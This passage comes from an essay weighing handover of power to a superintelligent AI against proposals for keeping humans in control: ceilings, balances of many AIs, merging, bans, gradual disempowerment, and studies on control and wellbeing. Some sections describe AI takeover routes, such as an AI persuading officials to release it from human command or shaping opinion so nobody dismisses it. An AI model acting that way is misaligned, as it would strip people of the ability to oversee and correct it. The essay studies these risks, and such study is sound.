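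Corrigibility creates another problem for the handover. An AI that accepts correction from the president would presumably give the missiles back when he asked, and one that refused would not be corrigible by him. Somebody would have to specify whose corrections count. A group able to correct the AI against everyone else's wishes would hold much of the power that people thought they had given to the AI.

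Alexander's condition that people determine that the AI is aligned "to our own satisfaction" also leaves it unclear who "we" are. The engineers at one laboratory might be satisfied long before the citizens of Brazil are, and those citizens would be right to ask for the evidence. Most of them could not assess it themselves and would have to trust experts or other AIs.

### Is government only a service?

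Pettit rejects the third premise because a master cannot give people non-domination by serving them well. Alexander's reader might reply that people are already dominated by whoever controls the nuclear weapons, and that one benevolent master is better than nine dangerous ones. John Locke mocked a similar bargain in the seventeenth century. He compared people who submit to an absolute ruler for protection from their neighbours to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Locke's objection applies only if the AI might turn out to be dangerous, but Pettit's would remain even if it could not.

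Zhou describes a different kind of loss. A friend of his who had never speedrun *Pokémon Blue* had Claude optimise a tool-assisted speedrun of the game, and got a world record after a couple of days of prompts. Zhou mentions this alongside Alexander's proposed prompt to a godlike AI. The record was real, but the friend had not done what people usually admire in a record-holder. Similarly, some citizens may value self-government partly because they do it themselves. This reason matters only to people who take part or would like to, so a liberal who has never attended a public meeting may not feel it at all.

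A more damaging reply works even if government is a service. People tolerate dependence on a water company because they can complain, sue, or persuade the city to hire another one. They would be much more reluctant to sign a permanent contract, even with an excellent company. So someone who sees the state as a service provider has a good reason to refuse an irreversible handover, even if they don't believe self-government is good in itself. Alexander could say that the right to change provider has no value once the provider is certain to be the best. That is true, but the argument then depends entirely, once again, on whether people can know that the provider is the best.

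The comparison also fails where people disagree about what the service should achieve. Engineers can measure whether water is clean, but not whether a country should let people sell their kidneys. The versions of handover differ most on who would decide such questions, and Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under handover. In *AI 2040*, voters would still decide them as part of the policy layer. Under "God", elections could continue, but only to inform the AI of people's wishes.

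### Are the alternatives worse?

Teslo begins her essay with a remark by someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence from arriving, and that once it did, he could see no option but rule by a benevolent AI, though he would have preferred a different outcome. He most feared that everyone might die. People like him accept handover mainly because of the fourth premise, and may not believe the third.

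*AI 2040* uses the same premise to explain why people should not simply keep AI at the level of human genius. Alexander's summary gives several reasons, the biggest being the risk that the agreement between the United States and China breaks down. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and then lapsed, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Either side might also hide about 1.5 per cent of its computing power. *AI 2040* estimates that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI possible on ordinary academic hardware, where no inspector could find it. Alexander himself adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which AI might have prevented.

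These are good reasons to doubt that a pause would last for ever, but they do not establish that handover is safer. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does happen, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He recommends the plan because he thinks everything else is worse. Mowshowitz likewise thinks handover is better than most alternatives, though not better than leaving superintelligence unbuilt.

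The laboratory employee's version is weaker. Handover may well be better than extinction, but so are many other outcomes, and he leaves out the option of not building superintelligence by saying that nobody can stop it. Teslo later wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. If they are right about themselves, a government could stop them, which would restore the option the employee leaves out.

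### Who agreed to this?

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that handover would turn out well, not that anyone is entitled to carry it out. A man whose neighbour sells his house without asking and buys him a better one may come out ahead, but he can still object that the house was not his neighbour's to sell. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and the argument for handover has no obvious place for it.

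*AI 2040* has governments make the decision, which is better than leaving it to a laboratory. But the governments that matter are those of the United States and China. The two countries have roughly a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese do not elect their government. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for shared benefits. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and describes including them as a nice gesture, since none of them could do much with AI anyway. That is probably an accurate account of their power, but it means that most of humanity would learn of a hugely important decision only after two governments had made it.

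A worldwide referendum would be a considerable improvement, but people who voted against the handover would still have to live under the AI, as would everyone born afterwards. A majority can reasonably bind a minority on most questions, partly because the minority may win a later vote. A permanent handover would rule out later votes, so a single vote, however fair, could not justify binding the minority in the way that regular elections do now.

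### Partial, total, reversible, irreversible

The objections about knowledge and consent are much stronger against some handovers than others. In a partial handover, an AI gets lasting authority over some matters, such as nuclear weapons, and in a total one it gets lasting authority over everything. Either kind may be reversible. For example, a country might put an AI in charge of its central bank and require two referendums, five years apart, to dismiss it. The AI's authority would be lasting because parliament could not end it quickly, but voters could still end it through the referendums.

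Total handovers are hard to keep reversible, even if the law allows people to take back control. If an AI had run a country's ministries for fifty years, people would have forgotten how to run them. The AI might also shape public opinion so that nobody wanted to dismiss it, and it could do this with the best intentions, by governing well. Partial handovers let people keep practicing government and retain some power to object.

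Partial handovers can still be irreversible, and the one in *AI 2040* more or less has to be. It is meant to remove the danger of a broken treaty or a sudden attack. If American voters could take the missiles back at the next election, China would have to prepare for that possibility, and the rivalry would resume. The AI ends the distrust only if neither side can undo the arrangement alone. In the 2030s, by contrast, the two countries rely on what *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each builds its new data centres where the other could quickly threaten them, so that if the deal collapses, the computing power is lost too. At that stage people can still go back to a world with less AI.

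One compromise would be for the AI to give up the weapons only if both governments and a large majority of other countries asked it to. Humanity would then keep collective control, but no single country could use that power against the rest. The AI would have to obey even a request it considered foolish, which a benevolent ruler with the final say would not do. People would also have to test whether it would obey, preferably with a small request first.

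### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that people should not yet choose between AI rule and human rule. He uses the word "viatopia", roughly "by way of this place", for a society that is not ideal but is well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks a civilisation can judge what will keep its options open, just as a teenager who does not know what she wants to do with her life can see that an education will keep hers open.

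MacAskill contrasts viatopia with designing a perfect society, because each generation has been confident about utopias that its descendants found appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he considers inadequate because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to rank them. John Rawls argued that some goods, such as health and freedom of thought, are useful to people whatever else they want. MacAskill looks for the equivalent for whole societies, and his provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low risks of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed one version, the "long reflection", in which humanity first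 makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a flourishing society would be.

On this view, irreversibly handing control to an AI in 2040 would be premature, even if the AI seemed benevolent, because it would rule out other futures before people had thought properly about them. A rule that humans must govern for ever would be a mistake for the same reason. People in a viatopia could let AIs do a great deal, hand over more if they came to think it wise, and take it back if they did not. The pause at human-level genius in *AI 2040* is somewhat like this, although the plan there is to finish within a decade or two, and a long reflection might need much more time.

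Viatopia is vague about power, however. MacAskill wants its structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so something has to stop a government or company that tries. If an AI does this, people have already handed over some control, and they may find that as hard to reverse as the handover in *AI 2040*. If humans do it, they face the broken treaties and secret projects that led Kokotajlo and his colleagues to propose a handover.

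Among Tegmark's scenarios, an egalitarian utopia protected by a gatekeeper would come closest to a viatopia, but the gatekeeper would rule out every future in which a superintelligence helps people. A viatopia would need a safeguard that people could remove once they had decided what future they wanted, and none of the twelve scenarios includes one.

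## Proposals for keeping people in control, and whether they could last

A safeguard that people can remove is worth having only while they can still remove it, and Buterin doubts that they could for long. He considers stories in which superintelligent machines take orders from unenhanced humans, such as Star Trek. Its starships have powerful computers, and one officer, Data, is an android, but the crew remains in command. Buterin calls this "an incredibly unstable equilibrium". He can picture it only as a stage about ten years before computers take over the ships completely and do away with large hallways, artificial gravity and climate control.

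### The captain and the computer

A captain in that position would be far less intelligent than her computer and would know less about what was going on. People often obey less able superiors, so this alone would not remove her, but Buterin expects competition to do so. If civilisations compete at all, those whose people leave the decisions to machines should outperform those whose people insist on control. Even a small disadvantage compounds over time. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 12 per cent a year because machines make the decisions while the other grows by 10 per cent because people check them, the first will be about 1.7 times as large as the second after thirty years.

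Some people in the industry think this is already happening. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who finds it easy to oppose handover in principle. But roon also thinks that for decades nothing has predicted an organisation's success better than siding with the machines, and that organisations devote more and more of themselves to that goal, whatever their original purpose. Roon gives no figures, and many companies have lost money on computers.

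Buterin also thinks the computers might persuade people to free them. He asks readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, and whether they could get the child to sign a paper setting them free if they could talk to the child for a long time. He has not run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is "a strong yes".

The persuasion argument applies only to a machine that wants to be free, or something it could get only by being free. The competition argument is harder to avoid because it also applies to perfectly obedient machines. In that case, people give up control themselves because they compete better when they stop giving orders.

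People could limit their own power to give up control of AI, much as courts refuse to enforce a contract signed by an eight-year-old. They might require a hundred officials in twenty countries to agree before anyone could release an AI from human command. This rule would stop an AI that had persuaded only one engineer. It would offer much less protection against an AI that could talk to all hundred officials for years, because their judgment would be like a child's compared with the AI's.

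Competition matters less if the losers can survive. Switzerland, protected by its mountains, never needed to be the strongest state in Europe. Good defensive technology might similarly let a civilisation keep people in charge even if that makes it somewhat less efficient than its rivals. This may be the best d/acc reply to Buterin's own argument, though he does not make the connection when he discusses Star Trek. That reply fails if a superintelligent attacker can get past any defence that people, who are slower, can build.

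### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them, whether or not those in charge are kind. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and make what people want because people have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Songs, customs and beliefs survive only if people take them up and pass them on.

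AI could end the need for people in every case, by doing the work, paying the taxes through its owners, fighting the wars and writing the songs. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version for a machine learning conference, distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. Weakening the implicit influence also weakens the explicit controls. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and a mutinous army. It would risk much less if it no longer depended on people for labor, taxes and soldiers. Losing influence in one area could also reduce people's influence in others, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politics and shape what people read and watch.

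Property and titles may not protect anybody. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Kings lost their absolute power and became figureheads. The interview also raises the possibility that democracy existed because states needed their people, and that it will turn out to be brief.

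Oil states offer a more recent comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, says that the governments of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil rather than their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after those citizens. It also says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Gulf monarchies have generally spent heavily on their citizens and given them little say in government. They therefore support the argument about control better than the argument about wellbeing, and somewhat resemble a caretaker scenario with a human caretaker. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build beforehand may survive.

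*Position* proposes that governments pass a "token tax" while they still have an incentive to. This would tax the use of AI by charging for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The tax could fund a good income for everyone. But it would also make the state depend on AI for revenue, and the same kind of dependence on oil is what makes oil states unresponsive to their citizens. People would receive the money only as long as a government that no longer needed them continued to obey the law.

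### Who would end up with the power

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, expresses doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. It argues that the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest. If AIs do what their owners want, the owners are still in control. If everyone has an AI that serves them faithfully, those AIs should warn them when their influence is declining and help them keep it.

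Duvenaud's examples fit this reply quite well, because aristocrats and kings lost their power to other people. But obedient AIs might not be enough. Suppose every shipping company would like to employ human captains but would go bankrupt if it were the only one to do so. Their AIs could all obey perfectly and still correctly advise them to dismiss the captains. The owners could avoid this only by agreeing on a rule, and they would need a government able to enforce it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* itself allows that a version of the scenario with moderately misaligned AI that doesn't seek power is distinct and interesting.

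Another post, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, criticises replies that examine one part of society at a time. An economist may assume that the state will share out the wealth, while a political scientist may assume that citizens will still have economic power over the state. Each relies on a protection that, by the other's analysis, would no longer exist. The post also describes researchers who follow the argument but then turn to more comfortable topics, such as the details of an economic model. This may well happen, but it doesn't show that the argument is right, since people also turn away from bad arguments.

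Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out people's reactions. In the accounts he examines, each harm makes the next one worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protest movements, movements against those movements, and differences between countries to slow or redirect the process. People will respond to what they believe about AI, much as depositors who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He coins the term "social singularity" for a break in the social order caused by the mere expectation of superintelligence, possibly before it exists.

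The public dispute over handover and the proposed American law to ban superintelligence give Jedlička some support. But conflict would not necessarily favour human control. A government that feared riots might rely more on machines and less on police officers who might refuse orders. Timing also matters, because people can put pressure on employers and governments only while they are still needed, and workers who have already been replaced can't stop production by striking.

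People can't resist losing control unless they notice it happening. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments rush from one visible emergency to the next and neglect the slow loss of human influence. Elections still take place, but representatives approve recommendations from algorithms that nobody can understand. A forecast that far ahead is speculative, though neglect of slow problems is already common. Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI for deception, has suggested one remedy. According to Mowshowitz, it wants AI companies to tell governments how much of their own research and development they have automated.

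The loss of control could start among people who use AI and believe they are in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams produce work more cheaply, they will displace people working without AI, even if the work does not reflect human values. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms that it says have shifted elections, although researchers still dispute how large such effects are.

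None of these processes would necessarily disempower people permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human agency from 0, for none, to 1, for strong influence, but a low score describes only the present. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Formal authority could survive both losses, so a working parliament would be little evidence that people still had influence or could regain it. The scale does not measure how influence is distributed, so a society in which one family decided everything might score as high as a democracy. Mowshowitz considers recovery unlikely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he wrote that people probably would not survive the process for long, and that he knew of no good solution.

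### A ceiling on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles. One calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other requires developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before AI passes each new threshold of capability. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows "and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

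The proposal addresses the captain's problem. If she is only somewhat less able than the computer, she can still follow most of its reasoning and is harder to fool. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible, because people cannot correct a machine without seeing what it is doing.

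OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. For a text of *N* words, it is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, raised to the power −1/*N*. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8.

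Laboratories can compute perplexity easily and compare results if they use the same text, but it is a strange way to measure AI relative to people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were already better than people at predicting the next word, so by this measure AI passed the human level while it was still far worse than people at most other tasks. The score also does not reflect how many copies of a model are running, and a million copies of a model just below the ceiling could together run a country even if no single copy could.

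Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thought the post excellent. Downes is right that a limit with no number does not bind anyone. But Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control, and called on every leading laboratory to promise the same. The public can hold a company to that promise, at least in principle.

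OpenAI's post looks at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, and the first two favor going faster. OpenAI says that competition drives progress and prevents concentrations of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But OpenAI also wants shared rules because, it says, its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". On the day the post appeared, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays show that companies can slow down voluntarily for a few weeks, but a ceiling would have to last for years and restrain companies and governments that had not agreed to it.

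According to Mowshowitz, Boaz Barak, an AI researcher at OpenAI, thinks success might look like people using aligned AIs to monitor other AIs. The aligned AIs would stay ahead and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

### Many AIs in balance

Another approach, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", accepts that AIs will become superintelligent but tries to stop any one of them from dominating. Many companies and people would develop many AIs, so an AI that tried to seize power would face others about as strong. Buterin presents this as the main alternative to plans for a single international body, such as a "multinational AGI consortium", which he thinks could easily grow into a minimal world government.

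Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended a version of the idea in August 2026, saying the best path is "delivering superintelligence to everyone" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He is surprised that other developers talk so much about doom, and he objects to the claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe.

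Buterin has practical experience of trying to keep power divided. Thousands of computers maintain Ethereum, and their operators can choose between several independently written programs, called clients. If most of them used the same client, an error in its code could affect the whole network, so Ethereum's community has tried to keep each client's share below half. Prysm, the largest, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. Buterin stresses that this took deliberate, coordinated effort and was "not some automatic market process". He adds that many ordinary markets have turned out to be natural monopolies.

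The example shows that people can restore a balance without a government if they want to. But changing clients is fairly easy, and a client can't resist when its users leave. Superintelligent AIs might resist. The gap between their abilities might also grow much faster, because an AI that improves itself can use each improvement to make the next. Suppose two AIs start with equal abilities, and one doubles its abilities every five months and the other every six. After five years the first has doubled twelve times and the second ten, so the first is four times as capable. Buterin thinks that once AIs are more powerful than people, no remaining force could restore the balance.

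He also says that people might still be pets under many AIs. Zuckerberg's version partly answers this, because each person would have an AI working for them. But having an AI would not make a person necessary. If the state and the economy could run without a woman's work, her AI could bargain for her, but she would have little for it to offer. Its usefulness would also depend on how much computing power she could afford, and a company with a million times as much could out-negotiate her on almost everything.

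### Merging with the machines

Buterin would prefer people to keep up with AI by becoming more capable themselves. He begins modestly, with software like Photoshop in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture, rather than the AI producing all of it from one instruction. He also mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI into parts that plan, act and interpret information, with people giving feedback in between.

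Buterin doubts that such tools will be enough. He argues that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that nobody using tools with their hands could compete with it. The next step would be brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and finally uploading. Uploaded people could protect themselves by keeping backups, which he considers the ultimate d/acc for physical security.

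He argues that if human feedback enters at every step, people have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, which makes the AI less likely to act against human values. He also argues that merging would win support more easily than a pause. In his view, the safety movement now tells developers to just stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. D/acc could encourage them to build, and even to make money, but to choose more carefully what they build.

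The main objection is that the human part may add nothing. Suppose a person does one step in every hundred at ordinary speed, while an AI does the other 99 a thousand times faster. Together they finish about 91 times as fast as the person would alone, but an AI doing all hundred steps would be about eleven times faster still, because the person's one step takes up nearly all of the pair's time. A faster connection to the brain could reduce the time the person spends reading and typing, but not the time spent thinking. In chess, a person and a computer working together could once beat the best computers, but the person now contributes little or nothing.

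Enhancing the brain itself could remove this bottleneck, but a mind that has replaced enough of its slow parts to keep pace may retain little of the original person. Buterin could reply that adults keep very little of the four-year-olds they were and do not regard growing up as a defeat. The comparison works best if each change is gradual and the person chooses it freely, rather than because everyone who refuses falls behind.

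Merging could also divide people, because whoever enhanced themselves first might rule everyone else. Buterin admits that these technologies may favour the powerful and that their effects are irreversible. He notes that unequal access to ChatGPT already separates people in a small way. Because brain-computer interfaces can write to the mind as well as read it, he wants a security-conscious open-source movement to lead the work rather than closed companies. A company that could alter its customers' wishes could still leave them feeling entirely in control. Timing is another difficulty, since interfaces today let paralysed people move a cursor or type, while some people in the industry expect superintelligence within three years. Merging therefore probably needs something like OpenAI's ceiling to give people time. That ceiling is meant to rise with human capabilities, so merging has a place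 in OpenAI's plan.

### Not building it

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". In *AI #197*, he adds that saying handover is not the plan "is not a plan", because strong forces will push towards handover once superintelligence exists. He thinks nobody should build a superintelligence unless they can at least say what they would do with an aligned one.

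If people never build superintelligence, they cannot lose control to it, and they do not need to solve alignment, measure intelligence or rewire their brains. They could still use AI of roughly today's kind, although it could make people unnecessary in many jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI, so a ban on superintelligence would not remove that danger.

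Buterin objects that somebody would build superintelligence despite a ban. To prevent this, he says, the world would need a government powerful enough to find every small group working on ordinary graphics chips and laptops. Teslo's acquaintance at a large laboratory also believed that nobody could stop superintelligence. Buterin's objection is strongest over the long run, as chips and methods improve. For now, training the most advanced models requires huge data centres that are hard to hide, so governments could enforce a ban for some years without searching people's laptops.

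A delay may be more popular than its opponents assume. In 2023, Buterin ran nine small polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise highly advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see everyone wait ten years. The group was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The respondents were his social media followers, who are not a representative sample, though they might be expected to like technology more than most people do. He wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing. A ban fits poorly with his view that someone will eventually build such AI, unless he sees it as a way to buy time.

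### Wang, Suleyman and Musk

Alexandr Wang of Meta finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unrestricted recursive self-improvement, or over an AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and concludes that people should not build such systems. He calls the belief that such an AI is inevitable "lazy thinking" and wants the industry to leave its default path. According to Giella, Wang told critics that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people rather than to make AI improve itself. Wang's view is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's promise of superintelligence for everyone, unless Meta means to deliver something much weaker than what Wang fears.

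In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says he wants very advanced AI that always works for people. He prefers systems for particular purposes, such as medicine, to an unlimited one that acts largely on its own. He admitted that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. Suleyman would mainly limit how widely and freely AI acts, whereas OpenAI's ceiling limits how capable it becomes. A superhuman diagnostic system that cannot trade shares or command troops seems easier to control than one that can. The proposal is commercially weak because customers will usually pay more for a system that can do both their accounts and their diagnoses.

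Elon Musk is more pessimistic about unenhanced people. He has said for over a decade that superintelligence will make human beings "like pet Labradors", and he recently repeated it, according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes. He supports technology to link brains to computers so that people keep an advantage, and his company Neuralink makes implants for this purpose. His view on merging is close to Buterin's, but he draws a different conclusion about how fast to proceed. On the day that Wang published his warning, Musk wrote that SpaceX would be "using a lot of SI [superintelligence] in the future".

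### Whether control is worth its price

Whether people can stay in control is a factual question, separate from the value question of whether they should make the sacrifices it requires. Teslo's acquaintance, for example, thinks that control cannot last but does not welcome its end. A contented handoverist, by contrast, could believe that people could easily stay in charge forever but would be foolish to do so.

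The proposals have different drawbacks. A ceiling or a ban could delay cures, and people who might have lived would die. Dividing power among many AIs reduces safety somewhat, because it also gives dangerous people access to them. People who merge with AI may lose part of what they now are. Someone who thinks control matters only as insurance would weigh these losses against the harm a bad ruler might do, while someone who values self-government for its own sake would accept more of them.

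If people are unsure whether control can last, trying to keep it and failing might be worse than deliberately handing it over to an AI they had chosen with care. Let *s* be the chance that control lasts, *V* the value of a future in which it does, *B* the value of one in which people lose it by accident, and *G* the expected value of a deliberate handover, including the risk that the AI turns out badly. Trying to keep control is better if *s* × *V* + (1 − *s*) × *B* is greater than *G*. With *V* at 100, *B* at 20 and *G* at 80, *s* has to be above 75 per cent. If a reader trusts AI less and puts *G* at 40, *s* only has to be above 25 per cent.

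Two people can therefore agree about how long control is likely to last and still disagree about whether to fight for it. The calculation also ignores any value people would get from governing themselves before they lost control. If that time counts for its own sake, even a ceiling that held for only fifty years could be worth what people gave up for it, as long as it left them no worse off when it failed.

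## What studies and surveys show about control and wellbeing

How much people should sacrifice for self-government is a value judgment, but arguments about it also rest on factual claims about people. Tegmark's protector god, for example, hides because it supposes that people are happier when they feel in control. Alexander's case for handover is more attractive if most people would hardly miss their say in government. Researchers can test such claims, though the experiments so far are mostly small and had other purposes.

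### Plants, films and visitors

The best-known evidence that control is good for people comes from a nursing home in Connecticut. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin described an experiment with 91 residents on two of its floors. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. He offered them a plant to look after and let them pick one of two evenings to see a film. On the other floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for making residents happy. These residents also got plants and a film, but nurses watered the plants and staff chose the evening. Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the experiment's purpose judged that 93 per cent of the residents with more responsibility had improved overall, while 71 per cent of the others had declined.

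After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. The result became famous as evidence that a sense of control can prolong life, but a correction soon followed because Rodin and Langer had made a statistical error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven, which falls short of the usual standard of significance. They had also assigned the two treatments by floor rather than by individual, so a kinder nurse on one floor could explain the results.

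Another experiment from 1976 suggests that the benefit may come from knowing what will happen rather than from deciding it. Richard Schulz split forty residents of a retirement home into four groups. Over two months, one group decided when students visited and how long they stayed, one only knew the schedule in advance, one got surprise visits, and one got no visits. Residents who set the schedule did better than those who got surprise visits or none, but no better than those who only knew when to expect the students. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later followed the residents for up to three and a half years. Those who had benefited most from the visits declined sharply after the visits ended, while the others did not. Much like the subjects of Pettit's potentate, they had depended on an arrangement that somebody else could stop.

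Larger studies ask people how free they feel. In 2018, Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia. People who felt more autonomous tended to be happier, and the link was moderately strong in both regions. But such questionnaires measure how much control people feel they have, and cheerful people may simply feel freer than gloomy ones.

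None of this is much evidence about collective control. The administrator ran the nursing home throughout the experiment and could have taken back every choice he gave the residents, so the home was a small caretaker scenario. If the results hold, they are evidence that a caretaker should leave people plenty of personal choice, which Tegmark's benevolent dictator already does. Personal and collective control also feel different. A resident can see that her plant is alive because she watered it, whereas a voter almost never sees her vote decide an election.

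Switzerland offers a more direct test, because some cantons give citizens much more power than others to start and decide referendums. In 2000, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer analysed a survey of about 6,000 residents and found that people in cantons with stronger democratic rights were more satisfied with their lives. Foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote on them, benefited less. This suggests that citizens valued taking part as well as any better policies that resulted. However, French-speaking and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker rights, and people there may be less satisfied for other reasons. When David Dorn and colleagues took language into account in 2008, using newer data, they found no robust effect. Both studies also compared only degrees of democracy, so their findings may not apply to rule by an AI.

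### Leaving the experience machine

Nozick expected people to refuse his experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) tested this on first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original story, 66 preferred real life. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradict the story, such as a fear that it would break down. Others thought waking up every two years would be depressing, a reason that someone who believes wellbeing consists only of pleasure could share.

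The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were also attached to the life they already had. In 2010 he reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine, and to decide whether to leave. People who refuse to enter the machine because they value reality should also want to leave it, while people who prefer what is familiar should stay. In 2011 Basil Smith asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question.

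| Life outside the machine | Who answered | Chose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in a maximum-security prison | 24 students (De Brigard) | 13% |
| The life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | About 24 students (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Not described | About 24 students (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Not at all like life so far | About 24 students (De Brigard) | 41% |
| A fresh start, without present friends or home | People in two countries (Smith) | 29% |

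Only 13 per cent of people chose reality in the prison version of the reversed story. Writers sometimes report this as the result for the reversed story in general, but hardly anyone would go to prison for the sake of reality. De Brigard's other results are too close together to tell apart, since with 24 answers chance can easily move a result near half by 20 points either way. They are well below the 84 per cent who chose reality in Weijers's survey, so attachment to a familiar life probably explains part of the 84 per cent. Still, roughly half of De Brigard's students would have given up the only life they knew to live in the real world. That is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasure and familiarity, at least in the versions that promised nothing better outside.

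Smith doubts that the people who stayed were biased. Leaving would mean losing their friends and homes, and he thinks it is rational to hold on to things of value. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, found some support for this among American online workers. He asked 140 of them about a machine that simulates other people but contains no real ones, and 42 per cent thought that entering it for good would be best for themselves. He asked another 101 to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, where nobody could reach them, and 68 per cent said they should enter. Much of people's apparent preference for reality may therefore be attachment to particular people. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still suspects status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to the meaning that users find in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

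In his earlier paper, Weijers had tried to remove these influences by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had enjoyed himself most there. The machine was chosen by 55 per cent, about 40 points more than in Nozick's original scenario. Of those points, 16 came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and 12 from the stranger having already spent half his life in the machine.

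A change in Weijers's wording comes closest to testing real control against felt control. In a 2011 version of the stranger's story, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", whereas in the later version it only "felt like" they did. Of 124 students given the 2011 version, 60 per cent recommended the machine, compared with 55 per cent of 77 given the later one, a difference chance could easily produce. Weijers did not intend this as a test, and some students may not have noticed the phrase, but the result is no evidence that real control mattered much to them.

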